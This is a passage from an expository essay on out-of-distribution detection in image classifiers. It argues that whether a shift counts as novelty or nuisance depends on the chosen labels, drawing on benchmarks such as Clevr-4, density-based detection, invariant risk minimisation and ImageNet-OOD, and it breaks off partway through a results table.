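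One experiment compared two networks, one trained to tell 100 dog breeds apart and the other trained to tell "dog" from 99 other classes, with the same 100 breeds merged into "dog". Both were then tested on 26 breeds that neither had seen. With merged breeds, all 15 detection methods had an AUROC between 50% and 53%, hardly better than guessing. With separate breeds, their AUROCs ranged from 58.9% to 76.5%.

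In another experiment, they used pictures from DomainNet, which are labelled by both object and style, such as painting or clip art. They trained some networks to recognise the object and others to recognise the style in the same pictures. The table gives the AUROC of maximum softmax probability in both experiments.

| What is new in the test pictures | Network trained on matching labels | Network trained on other labels |
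|---|---|---|
| Dog breed | 74.0% (breeds) | 51.4% ("dog" and 99 other classes) |
| Object | 75.1% (objects) | 51.4% (styles) |
| Style: clip art | 84.5% (styles) | 53.0% (objects) |
| Style: quick line drawings | 94.8% (styles) | 80.4% (objects) |

The last row shows that the labels are not the only factor. A network trained only on objects still detected the line drawings fairly well. It recognised the object in just 14.5% of them, compared with 61.7% for clip art in the corresponding experiment. Long and colleagues suggest that line drawings differ from the training pictures in the features the network uses to recognise objects.

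They conclude that it is inappropriate to test a CIFAR-10 model on unseen breeds, because a model with a single label for all dogs has no way to detect them. That's reasonable advice for comparing detectors. But a kennel club that had bought such a model would still want to know about new breeds, and it should conclude that it needs a different model.

### A new class can be a covariate shift

The type of shift also depends on which labels are on the list. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons of them. A cartoon cat is still labelled "cat", so the labelling function, P(y|x), has not changed.

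If the labelling function names the animal in each picture and has a name for every species, it assigns "fox" to pictures of foxes even before any appear in the data. When foxes appear, P(x) changes but the function does not, so the arrival of a new class meets the original definition of covariate shift. It counts as a semantic shift only if one limits the labels to the classes in the training set.

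The training set contains neither cartoons nor foxes. Anyone who counts the cartoon cat as covariate shift is therefore already applying the labelling function P(y|x) to a kind of picture absent from training. Someone who objects that P(y|x) was never defined for fox pictures, because there were none in training, has to appeal to the list of labels to explain why the same objection doesn't rule out cartoons.

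Some statisticians include the new class in the list of labels in advance. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* (2025) numbers the classes from 0 to K and defines class K as novel because it appears only in the test data. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) treats the arrival of a new class as a change in how common each label is, while P(x|y), the distribution of pictures within each class, stays the same.

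Suppose that half the training pictures show cats and half show dogs, that the test pictures are 40% cats, 40% dogs and 20% foxes, and that every picture clearly shows its animal. If the labels are cat, dog and fox, P(y) changes from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). This is a label shift in the sense of Garg and colleagues, and also a semantic shift according to *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026), which defines semantic shift as a change in P(y). It is also a covariate shift, because the correct label for each picture stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* instead defines semantic shift as a change in the relationship between input and target, which has not changed under these three labels.

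The argument requires each picture to determine its label. If dogs and foxes are equally likely to produce a particular blurred picture, and cats never produce it, then P(dog|x) is 1 before foxes arrive and 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3 afterwards. P(y|x) has changed, so the arrival of foxes no longer counts as covariate shift.

### Ink on skin, pills and metal nuts

In published work, the type of shift can depend on the labels even within a single paper. Anthony and colleagues class ink on skin as a covariate shift, but ink on pills and metal nuts as a semantic shift (a "new defect").

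This is correct because the labels differ. The skin classifier has the labels "benign" and "malignant", and ink doesn't change which one applies. The nut classifier has the labels "no defect", "bent", "flipped" and "scratch". Ink on a nut is a defect that none of these labels describes.

Other labels would reverse both classifications. If the factory sorted its nuts only into "sell" and "reject", an inked nut would belong to the existing "reject" class, and the ink would be a covariate shift. If a hospital archivist sorted skin photographs into those with a ruler, those with a colour chart and those with neither, photographs with a surgeon's ink mark could well be a new class.

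Anthony and colleagues want a detector to flag the ink in all three settings. They define OOD operationally and set no fixed quantitative boundary, because they think an absolute boundary would presuppose a perfect detector.

### Four groupings of the same pictures

In *No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery*, Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2023) built Clevr-4, a dataset of computer-generated scenes in which no grouping takes priority over the others. Each scene contains one to ten objects that share a shape, a texture and a colour, so the scenes can be sorted by shape, texture, colour or count, with ten classes in each case. The researchers drew each property at random and independently of the others, so knowing the objects' shape doesn't help predict their colour.

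The dataset was designed for category discovery, in which a program is given labels for some classes and has to find the rest. The paper's example is a supermarket that has labelled its spaghetti and penne. The program should then separate macaroni from fusilli rather than sort the packets by colour, although colour would also be a valid way to sort them.

To find out which grouping best fits the features of existing models, the researchers took features from ten networks trained on other pictures. They clustered these without labels using k-means, a standard algorithm that groups pictures with similar features, then matched the ten clusters to the ten classes to get the highest accuracy. Chance accuracy is about 10%, or slightly more because of this matching.

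| Model | Texture | Shape | Colour | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 11.6% | 98.1% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 12.4% | 78.7% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| MAE | 15.1% | 13.5% | 64.7% | 13.9% |

DINOv2, trained on 142 million images, found the shapes almost perfectly but was near chance on the other three properties. Eight other models also favoured shape. The exception was MAE, which was trained to fill in hidden parts of images and favoured colour. The models therefore differ in which property dominates their features, and none did well on all four.

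These scores come from 2023 models, but the limit on them applies to any model. As Vaze and colleagues point out, k-means produces one clustering, which can't agree with several independent groupings. After the matching, each cluster stands for one shape and one colour. A picture can be counted as correct for both only if it has the shape and colour of its cluster. Ten of the hundred combinations of shape and colour meet this condition, and they account for 10% of the pictures. Every other picture can be correct for either shape or colour, but not both. The two accuracies therefore can't add up to more than 110%, apart from small irregularities in the sample. DINOv2's add up to 109.7%. A similar calculation for all four groupings gives a maximum average accuracy of about 38%, and DINOv2 had the highest average of the ten models at 33.5%.

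The pictures contain enough information for every grouping. A small network trained with all the labels for one grouping at a time reached 99.1% accuracy on texture, 100% on shape, 100% on colour and 96.8% on count. With labels for only half the classes, the researchers' own method sorted the remaining colours with 99.2% accuracy, but the remaining textures with only 55.5%.

Clevr-4 is unusual because its properties are independent by design. In nature, properties often go together, as a bird's beak, plumage and size do. On photographs of 200 bird species, clustering DINOv2's features without labels matched the species 68% of the time, about 140 times the rate expected from chance. On photographs of aircraft, it matched the model only 19% of the time. So one grouping can stand out in real pictures, but a person may still want another, such as sorting the birds by what they are doing.

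### Telling a model which grouping to use

Conditional representation learning, a newer line of research, derives features for a criterion the user names, such as colour, because one set of features won't suit every purpose. *Semantic Purification for Conditional Representation Learning* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this without retraining any network. A language model first lists words that describe the criterion, and CLIP turns these words into vectors. The method then projects each picture's CLIP vector onto the space spanned by the word vectors, which removes differences in other directions.

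In practice some of them remain. CLIP's training never required it to keep the spaces for colour and shape apart, so they overlap, and information about shape leaks into the colour features. Wang, Lyu and colleagues reduce the leakage by discarding the parts of the word space that are less specific to the criterion and by removing the directions that belong to a competing criterion before they project the pictures.

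They tested the method on about 10,500 Clevr-4 pictures, again with k-means. The table compares the method with plain CLIP features and with CRL, an earlier method of the same kind.

| Grouping | Plain CLIP | CRL | Wang, Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 12.2% | 87.3% | 89.9% |
| Shape | 73.2% | 81.8% | 90.7% |
| Count | 19.0% | 26.3% | 29.8% |
| Texture | 13.1% | 25.2% | 28.3% |

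The accuracies for colour and shape now add up to 180.6%. A single clustering could not reach this total, but the method produces a new clustering for each criterion. CLIP's features already contained the colours, although clustering them without a criterion gave a colour accuracy close to chance.

Texture and count improved much less. A fully trained network can identify both from the images, so the problem must be in CLIP's features or in the words used to query them. Naming a criterion helps only if the representation keeps the relevant information in a usable form.

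Wang, Lyu and colleagues call the directions they remove the "noise subspace". Their method selects shape as the noise when the target is colour, and colour when the target is shape. Removing the wrong directions reduces accuracy, which fell from 27.9% to 24.8% when texture was the target and shape was removed. The pictures and the network are the same in each run, so whether shape is signal or nuisance depends only on the user's request.

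### What if the labels are fixed?

Someone who thinks the distinction between semantic and covariate shift is objective can accept all of this. Yang and colleagues tie semantic shift to the label space from the start, and Long and colleagues remark that the task usually fixes the labels in practice. Once Ann has decided to sort by shape, it is a fact that a blue cube is a cube, whatever Ben wants. Anyone can then classify attributes as Wang, Vaze and Han do, by asking whether a change in the attribute could change the label.

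This reply is correct as far as it goes. The type of a shift is relative to the labels, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Similarly, a passenger walking through a moving train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and one can measure either one correctly or incorrectly. But somebody or something still has to fix the labels first, and the proof shows that unlabelled pictures can't do it. Whether the world makes some labels better than others, as one might think it does with the names of diseases, is a further question.

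It is also hard to specify labels that settle every case, and labelling training examples is not enough to do so. Suppose that every red cube in a training set has the label A and every yellow sphere has the label B. These labels fit a rule about shape and a rule about colour equally well. A blue cube is an A in an unusual colour under the shape rule, but it belongs to a new class under the colour rule. A written definition would settle this case, but definitions also leave some cases undecided.

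Some labels overlap, so the type of shift can depend on how broadly one reads a label, even when the list of labels stays the same. The pill classifier used by Anthony and colleagues has the labels "no defect", "contamination", "crack", "faulty imprint" and "scratch". They treat ink on a pill as a new defect, but an inspector could reasonably call it contamination, which would make it a known class in an unfamiliar form.

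Other cases were not foreseen when the labels were chosen. The review *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian-recognition model shown a realistic picture of a human on an advertising board, and holds that the model should express uncertainty because the picture belongs to no known class. That seems right if the model is used to decide whether a car should brake, but if the task is to count human figures in street scenes, the picture may show a familiar class on an unusual surface.

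Labels can be vague as well. A factory may use the label "bent" without saying how bent a nut has to be, and a nut slightly more crooked than any in the training set could then count as either bent or sound. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares this problem to removing grains from a heap. The factory can set a limit in millimetres and then decide by measuring the nut. But the limit depends on what the nuts are for, since a nut for a garden gate can be more crooked than one for an aircraft.

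Fixed labels settle the type of shift for most pictures. A sharp photograph of a fox, for example, clearly shows neither a cat nor a dog. But a clinic or a factory most needs a detector for borderline cases, because people are unlikely to have planned for them.

A detector may be unable to apply even a complete and precise set of labels to unlabelled pictures. According to Garg and colleagues, finding a new class in such pictures is usually ill-posed, meaning that the data don't determine a unique answer. It becomes well-posed in their setting because they assume that pictures within each class keep the same distribution. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) drops this assumption, letting the known classes change while a new one arrives, and shows that the conditions used in earlier work on label shift are no longer sufficient to identify the new class.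 If Ann receives a batch of odd-looking objects, they may have a new shape, or they may be cubes photographed from an unusual angle. Her labels make one of these answers correct, but she may not be able to tell which from the pictures alone.

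## Can unlabelled data show which variations are nuisance?

No rule can sort shifts correctly for both Ann and Ben, but a rule might still suit most people most of the time. Many novelty detectors learn from unlabelled data, and their designers hope that the important differences will stand out in it. These might be the rare differences, or the ones that make an input least similar to the others overall. Failing that, a program might at least be able to separate the factors that produced the data. There are theorems against each of these hopes, though their assumptions can be questioned.

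### Rarity depends on the units

The obvious approach is to flag rare inputs. A program estimates from the training data how densely inputs are packed around each point x, and flags any input whose density p(x) falls below a threshold. Density is probability per unit of measurement, such as a millimetre, so it depends on how the inputs are measured.

Suppose the moles seen at a clinic are circular, with diameters spread evenly between 2 and 10 mm. Every diameter then has the same density, 1/8 per millimetre. If we measure the moles by area instead, going from 2 to 3 mm in diameter adds about 4 mm², while going from 9 to 10 mm adds about 15 mm². The same number of moles is spread over a wider range of areas at the large end, so large moles have a lower density per square millimetre. A detector that flags the 5% of moles with the lowest density will therefore flag those wider than 9.6 mm. If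 we instead use the curvature of the edge, which is 2 divided by the diameter, the small moles are more spread out, and the same rule flags those narrower than 2.4 mm.

The general formula for an invertible change of description z = f(x) is

p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |f′(x)|.

For inputs with several measurements, the determinant of the matrix of partial derivatives replaces f′(x). *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) uses this formula to show that density means little by itself. For a single measurement, replacing each value with its percentile, written as a fraction, makes f′(x) equal to p_X(x), so the new density is 1 everywhere. A similar recoding works for any number of measurements if the density is positive everywhere in a region without gaps or dents. Under the same condition, for almost any continuous positive score, some invertible recoding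 makes each input's density equal to its score. Recoding can therefore rank the inputs from common to rare in nearly any order without losing information about them.

Le Lan and Dinh argue that a detector with unlimited data should give the same result for an object however the object is represented. A classifier would, since a melanoma is still a melanoma when its diameter is converted to an area. But a density-based detector can give different results, because changing the representation can change which objects have low density.

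Density can also fail to match what looks anomalous to a person. In one of their examples, about one pixel in 1,000 is white, one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, and the rest are close to black. The white pixels look anomalous, but a detector using the exact density flags only the dark grey ones. White and near-black pixels have the same density because the near-black shades occupy a volume of colour space 1,000 times as large as the white ones.

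### The house-number puzzle

These results bear on a puzzle that Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues describe in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018). They trained Glow, a neural network that computes a density for each picture, on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10. They expected it to give low densities to the house numbers of SVHN, but it gave them higher densities than it gave the CIFAR-10 pictures.

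A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave pictures of house numbers a higher density than new CIFAR-10 pictures. In bits per colour value, where fewer bits mean a higher density, house numbers averaged 2.39 and new CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46. Since each picture has 3,072 colour values, the density of a typical house number was about 2^3,300 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 picture. Two other kinds of model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, also gave house numbers the higher density. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 pictures the higher density.

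Le Lan and Dinh suggest that it may be wrong to expect a low density for inputs people consider strange, even if the density is estimated perfectly. Other researchers blame errors in the estimated density. They argue that if house numbers never occur in the training distribution, their true density is zero under any invertible recoding, so a model that gives them a high density is wrong. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight random noise in the pixels makes every picture possible, so one can't assume that the true density is exactly zero.

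The estimation account may well be right about house numbers, but it wouldn't help to identify nuisances, because a photograph from a new camera and a photograph of a new disease could both have zero density under the training distribution.

### Nobody chooses a representation at random

One may object that these recodings are contrived, and Le Lan and Dinh concede that people rarely design features to mislead a detector. Density can also work very well when the features are suitable. Hoshen's *Representation Learning in Anomaly Detection* (2023) reports that AUROC on a standard CIFAR-10 test rose from around 65% to nearly 99% in five years, mostly because of better learned features. One simple and successful method is a nearest-neighbour detector that uses features from a large network trained on ImageNet.

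This is a good reason to keep using such detectors, but their success comes from the features. People labelled ImageNet by the objects in its pictures, so features learned from those labels are likely to make a strange object easier to detect than a strange background. Raw pixels also reflect human choices. Le Lan and Dinh point out that manufacturers tuned film and sensors to do well on the "Shirley card", a reference portrait for calibrating colour.

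A designer can make the assumption explicit by dividing p(x) by a background density q(x), which describes how anomalies are distributed. A recoding divides both densities by the same |f′(x)|, so their ratio does not change. But the designer has to supply q, because normal data don't show how anomalies are distributed. In the mole example, flagging a low density per square millimetre is equivalent to assuming that anomalous moles are spread evenly over all areas, while flagging a low density per millimetre assumes an even spread over all diameters.

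### More attributes, less sensitivity

A designer who doesn't know which attribute will matter may decide to measure all of them. Reiss, Cohen and Hoshen (2023), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this has a drawback. They imagine an explorer inspecting stones in a mine, where one stone is the largest, another the hardest and another the softest. The more attributes the explorer considers, the less an unusual value in any one of them counts.

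In their mathematical model, a normal input has d independent attributes, each following a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An anomaly differs only in that one attribute has mean Δ instead of 0. The detector knows the distribution of normal inputs exactly and flags inputs of low density, here those with a large squared distance from the centre, ‖x‖² = x₁² + … + x_d². Under the theorem, if the false positive rate is held fixed while d grows, the true positive rate falls towards it, and the gap between them shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

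The reason is that the irrelevant attributes add noise. For normal inputs, ‖x‖² has mean d and variance 2d. For anomalies it has mean d + Δ² and variance 2d + 4Δ². (The paper prints the anomalies' mean as 2d + Δ², but its integrals use the correct value.) The anomaly therefore adds Δ² on average, however many attributes there are, while the standard deviation of the total grows like √(2d). When d is large, both totals approximately follow a normal distribution. To allow 5% false positives, one sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the mean for normal inputs, and the share of anomalies detected is

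1 − Φ((1.645√(2d) − Δ²) / √(2d + 4Δ²)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t.

Suppose Δ = 3, so the anomaly lies three standard deviations from the mean on the relevant attribute. The table gives the exact figure for a single attribute and the approximation for the rest.

| Number of attributes | Anomalies detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
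| 100 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 6% |

A detector that raised alarms at random would detect 5%.

The theorem applies only to detectors that score inputs by density. A detector could instead check each attribute separately and raise an alarm if any of them is extreme. In the same model, with the same 5% false-positive rate, this detects about 35% of anomalies with 100 attributes and 19% with 1,000. The improvement over density scoring relies on an assumption about the representation, namely that the anomaly shows up in one of the listed attributes. If each listed attribute were a blend of all the underlying ones, the displacement would be spread across the whole list and the advantage would disappear.

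Another objection is that real attributes are rarely independent. A thousand features of a photograph may vary together so much that they amount to a few dozen independent ones, which would make the loss smaller. Reiss and colleagues expect their principle to hold for more complex distributions but have not proved it.

A similar pattern appears in real data. One experiment used a table of eight attributes, such as glucose level, insulin and age, for patients with and without diabetes. The researchers trained a nearest-neighbour detector on healthy patients and tested whether it flagged the diabetic ones. They started with the most relevant attribute and added the others in order of relevance. AUROC rose until the detector used four attributes and fell with each one after that. Putting the attributes in this order requires some knowledge of diabetes, which a table of healthy patients doesn't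 provide. A doctor looking for a different disease would probably need a different order.

Their experiments with photographs suggest that the information is often present in the features but hidden by other variation. For unusual hair colour in pictures of celebrities, the best of five nearest-neighbour detectors had an AUROC of 59.7%. A simple classifier trained on the same features with labelled examples of the anomalies reached 85.3%. Training the network with labels for the relevant attribute can also help. In pictures of cars, a detector trained with labels for the car model recognised new models with an AUROC of 96.8%, compared with 67.1% when the labels gave the direction of view instead.

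Hoshen concludes that a successful detector must use the smallest set of attributes that includes the anomalous one, and that no single representation can suit every task. In factories and security work, people often know enough to choose the attributes. For surveillance video, Reiss and Hoshen used only the type of object, its speed and people's posture, and got the best results on the three most popular datasets.

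Scientific discovery is harder, because nobody knows in advance which attribute will be interesting. As a first step, Hoshen asks researchers to find the most anomalous image in ImageNet, a problem he calls deceptively simple. It may have no answer until someone specifies in what respect the image should be anomalous.

### Similarity and the ugly duckling

In 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved that if we count every respect in which two things are alike, any two distinct objects are equally similar. We therefore can't avoid choosing which attributes to count. The result is known as the ugly duckling theorem because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other.

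Suppose there are three objects, a duckling D and two swans, S and T. To count their possible properties, we can treat each property as the set of objects that have it, which gives 2³ = 8 properties. Two objects agree on a property if both have it or both lack it.

| Objects with the property | S and T agree | D and S agree | D and T agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes |
| D | yes | no | no |
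| S | no | no | yes |
| T | no | yes | no |
| D and S | no | yes | no |
| D and T | no | no | yes |
| S and T | yes | no | no |
| D, S and T | yes | yes | yes |

Each pair agrees on four properties out of eight. With n objects, any two agree on exactly half of the 2ⁿ properties.

The proof depends on giving every property the same weight. Suppose the swans are white and the duckling is not, so whiteness is the property that only S and T have. If whiteness counts three times and every other property once, the total weight is 10. The swans now agree on 6 of the 10, while the duckling agrees with each swan on only 4. But suppose D and S also live on one pond and T lives on another. If the pond gets the triple weight instead of whiteness, the duckling and S are the most similar pair.

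In practice, everyone gives some properties more weight than others. People's sense of similarity is far from arbitrary, since it helped their ancestors recognise food and predators. That is a reason to trust it for purposes like those, but it may be a poor guide to skin cancer or faulty aircraft parts. Critics of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's artificial predicates maintain that nature itself favours some properties. Whether it does is a question about the world, which counting properties alone can't answer.

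The training data can supply a kind of weighting, as they do for the Mahalanobis distance. A detector that uses this distance in effect treats whatever varied during training as a nuisance and whatever stayed the same as important.

This is sensible if the training set contains all the variation that people want to ignore. But if every training photograph came from the same camera, such a detector may be especially sensitive to a change of camera. The clinic can correct this by adding photographs from other cameras, which it will do because it has already decided that the camera doesn't matter. If it also added photographs of psoriasis, the detector would learn to ignore psoriasis.

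### Separating the factors

To ignore colour, a detector must be able to separate it from everything else. Researchers working on disentanglement try to learn this separation from unlabelled pictures. They assume that a few factors, such as an object's shape, colour and position, generate each picture, and they look for a representation in which each factor has its own number. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning such a representation from unlabelled data is impossible in general without further assumptions about the data and the learning method.

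Suppose that two independent numbers generate each picture, the object's length a and its hue b, and that both follow a standard normal distribution. Now define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

Like the original pair, u and v are independent, follow a standard normal distribution, and contain the same information. If they were the true factors, the same pictures would appear with the same frequencies, so no number of pictures can show which pair is real. If u and v are the true factors, a program that separates length from hue has mixed u with v, because changing u alone changes both length and hue.

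The theorem extends this example to any two or more independent factors that have a density. There are infinitely many ways to recode them so that every new factor depends on every old one while the distribution stays the same.

The best reply is that the theorem covers every conceivable way of generating pictures, but real pictures may be generated in only a few of them. For instance, independent component analysis can recover the factors if they combine linearly and don't follow normal distributions. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) accepts that the data may be enough in practice, because a model may naturally tend towards the true factors rather than the scrambled ones.

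Locatello and colleagues tested whether the methods of the time happened to recover the known factors. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets of fairly simple images, and scored each model against those factors. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and settings together explained 59%, and the rest was due to the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training.

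Some runs separated the factors well, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify those runs without labels. They also tried choosing the settings on one dataset, where labels were available, and using them on another. The resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one in 59.3% of trials, compared with about 50% expected from a useless procedure. Later methods may do better, especially if they have extra information such as the order of frames in a video.

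Even perfect separation of the variations would not show which ones are nuisance. The exact shape and colour of the objects in every Clevr-4 picture are known, but this doesn't determine whether a user should ignore colour.

### Stability across environments

A more promising proposal uses labels as well as pictures. It treats a feature as a nuisance if its relation to the label changes between environments. An environment is a set of data collected under the same conditions, such as at one hospital or in one country.

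*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with pictures of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so a network may learn to label any green landscape a cow, and then fail to recognize a cow on a beach. But suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand in pastures, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass then varies between countries while the link between cows and their shape does not, and a program can use this difference to discard the grass.

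Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, looks for a representation Φ on which a single classifier w is the best possible one in every training environment. If R_e is the average loss in environment e, the problem is to

minimise Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to w minimising R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every e.

A representation that includes grass tends to violate the condition, because the best weight for grass differs between the two countries. In practice, a penalty replaces the strict condition and grows as the classifier departs from the best one in each environment.

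They tested the method on handwritten digits. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 another, then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a digit's shape predicts its label 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green so that the colour matched the label 80% of the time in the first training environment, 90% in the second, and only 10% in the test.

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
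|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on the pooled data | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Ordinary training relied on colour and did far worse than guessing when the link between colour and label reversed. IRM did almost as well as the network trained without colour, although nobody had specified colour as a nuisance.

Which feature counts as nuisance still depends on the labels. Suppose the task is to sort the same digits into red and green. Given the researchers' percentages, a digit's shape matches its colour 65% of the time in the first environment, 70% in the second and 30% in the test. Shape now has the unstable relation to the label, so IRM should discard it.

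Which variation looks like the nuisance also depends on how the data are divided into environments. Suppose the wrong labels came from two annotators who each labelled half of the digits in each original environment, and that one mislabelled 10% and the other 40%. If the training digits are grouped by annotator instead, colour matches the label 85% of the time in both groups, while shape matches it 90% of the time in one and 60% in the other. Shape now looks like the nuisance, although the pictures and their labels are the same.

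Arjovsky and colleagues recognise this problem. A random division of the data is useless because both halves have the same distribution, and an arbitrary one can destroy the relation that one hopes to find. They note that shuffling data "is something that we do, not something that Nature does for us", and they regret this routine practice because it discards the record of where each example came from.

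Other researchers have tried to find the environments automatically. *Conformal Inference for Invariant Risk Minimization* (2023) describes a method called EIIL, which searches for the division that maximises IRM's penalty. But the coloured digits can be divided to make either colour or shape unstable, so such a search needs some basis for choosing between the two divisions. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) describes ZIN, which learns the environments and the stable features together using auxiliary information about each example, but the user has to choose that information.

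Even with good environments, IRM can fail if there are too few of them. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study a model in which some features have a fixed relation to the label and d_e others are unstable, meaning that their relation to the label varies between environments. If the data are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more than d_e environments, but relies on unstable features when there are d_e or fewer. In the non-linear case, they prove that some predictors almost satisfy IRM's condition in training but behave like ordinarily trained predictors in a sufficiently different environment. The coloured digits have only one unstable feature and two training environments, which may be why IRM did so well on them. Photographs of skin can differ in lighting, camera, hair, ink and much else,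 so a clinic might need data from many hospitals.

IRM's stability also came with lower accuracy in the two training environments, about 17 percentage points below ordinary training. If the colours will always match the labels 80% to 90% of the time, it makes sense to use them. Someone has to decide which environments the system should be ready for. Arjovsky and colleagues allow for a very wide range, including hypothetical environments in which we "switch off the Sun".

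IRM can nonetheless find nuisances that nobody has named. Suppose that two hospitals mark melanomas with surgical ink at different rates. The link between ink and cancer then differs between them, and a network trained with IRM on data from both could learn to disregard ink even if its designers had never thought about it. Anyone can check whether the link differs, and the result doesn't depend on what they want it to be. Once people have chosen the labels and environments, they can therefore use data to identify many of the nuisances.

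The method is less useful for recognising a new class, because it selects features by how they relate to the existing labels. If no training hospital has supplied a picture of psoriasis, the data can't show how the scales of psoriasis relate to any diagnosis. A representation that keeps only what reliably separates benign from malignant lesions may discard the scales. Long and colleagues found a similar problem in networks trained with a single label for all dog breeds, which could hardly detect a new breed.

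## What do present detectors treat as new?

Every detector ranks inputs from familiar to strange, so it treats some variations as nuisance and others as novelty, even if nobody decided which should be which. Researchers can find out how a detector sorts them by changing one kind of variation at a time and observing the scores. The results depend on the training labels, the image augmentations, the pretraining and, to some extent, the network's architecture.

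### Known classes under new conditions

In the usual test, the in-distribution (ID) images come from the same dataset as the training images. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) makes the test harder by adding covariate-shifted ID images, which show known classes under new conditions. A detector has to accept these images as well as flag new classes.

One test uses a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the usual version, a detector based on maximum softmax probability distinguishes unseen MNIST digits from letters with an AUROC of 88.8%. Adding house numbers and a second set of digits to the ID side lowered AUROC to 32.5%. With pictures of clothing instead of letters, it fell from 99.4% to 39.7%. Both results are well below the 50% expected from guessing, so the detector was usually less confident about the digit and scored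 it as more novel.

The size of the drop depends on the proportion of digits from each source, which the benchmark designer chooses. The ID side contained 10,000 MNIST digits and 35,330 digits from other sources, including house numbers. If the detector still separated letters from MNIST digits with an AUROC of 88.8%, the overall AUROC of 32.5% implies an AUROC of about 17% for the other digits alone. With equal numbers of MNIST and other digits, the overall AUROC would have been about 53%.

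The paper also introduces a score that measures only style, using the averages and standard deviations of the features in the network's first layer. These mostly reflect things like contrast and texture. In the usual test, this score separated MNIST digits from letters with an AUROC of 99.8%, and from clothing with 99.9%, so a detector could do almost perfectly on that test without recognising any digits.

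Their own method, SEM, tries to cancel the style. If x stands for the features in the last layer and xₙ for the style features in the first, the score is

SEM = log p(x) − log p(xₙ).

This would leave only the probability of the semantic features if style and content were independent and xₙ captured all of the style. In the full-spectrum test, SEM reached 96.7% on letters and 80.2% on clothing. It also did better than maximum softmax probability on medical images, recognising CT scans as new with an AUROC of 99.5%, compared with 11.3%. The network in that test was trained on chest X-rays from one Spanish region, and X-rays from two other sources were also counted as ID.

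But for the same X-ray network, SEM reached only 52.5% on the everyday photographs of CIFAR-10, hardly better than guessing. Cancelling the style, by treating the first-layer statistics as nuisance, made the detector more tolerant of X-rays from other hospitals but less able to recognise everyday photographs as new. Someone sorting fabrics by texture would want to keep those statistics.

### New classes under familiar conditions

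Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built a test set, ImageNet-OOD, whose conditions differ as little as possible from those in training. It contains 31,807 pictures of 637 new classes, taken from the larger collection to which ImageNet-1K belongs. They removed doubtful classes, such as violas, which look like the violins in the training set. The final selection and review, done by eye, took 26 hours. They also removed every class of living thing, because the hierarchy of names for these was inconsistent, so the results cover new objects and scenes but not new animals.

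Across 13 networks, maximum softmax probability, the oldest and simplest of the nine detectors tested, had a mean AUROC of 79.8% on ImageNet-OOD. The best of the others reached 80.7%, and a nearest-neighbour detector reached only 59.3%. But several of the newer detectors had scored clearly higher than maximum softmax probability on OpenImage-O, a set of new classes from a different source. One of them, ASH-B, was 5.5 points ahead there but 0.3 points behind on ImageNet-OOD. Much of its advantage on OpenImage-O probably came from differences between the two collections.

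Another experiment compared the two kinds of shift directly, using sketches of known classes as ID and photographs of new classes as OOD. All nine detectors did worse than guessing. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 46.4%. The nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 26.3%, so it rated the sketch as more novel than the photograph in about 74% of pairs.

A very small change in conditions can make detectors rate a known object as much less familiar. In one example, a network recognised an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and three newer detectors rated the picture as more familiar than 99% of the pictures in ImageNet-OOD. When the researchers zoomed in on the ostrich, the network still recognised it with 98% confidence, but two of the detectors now rated it as more familiar than only about 61% of those pictures.

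Some of this sensitivity exists before training. The researchers ran seven detectors on networks with random parameters. Such a network has not been trained on any pictures, so none should register as more familiar than others, and AUROC should be 50%. It was about 50% for ImageNet-OOD pictures, but the detectors rated heavily blurred photographs as new and noisy ones as familiar. This difference came from the way the network and the scores process a picture.

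More recent measurements show the same pattern. Long and colleagues ran ten detectors on a network trained on ImageNet-1K, with eight test sets in place of the OOD data. The table gives the average AUROC of the ten detectors.

| Test set | What it contains | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | New species | 91.3% |
| Textures | Surfaces and patterns | 91.2% |
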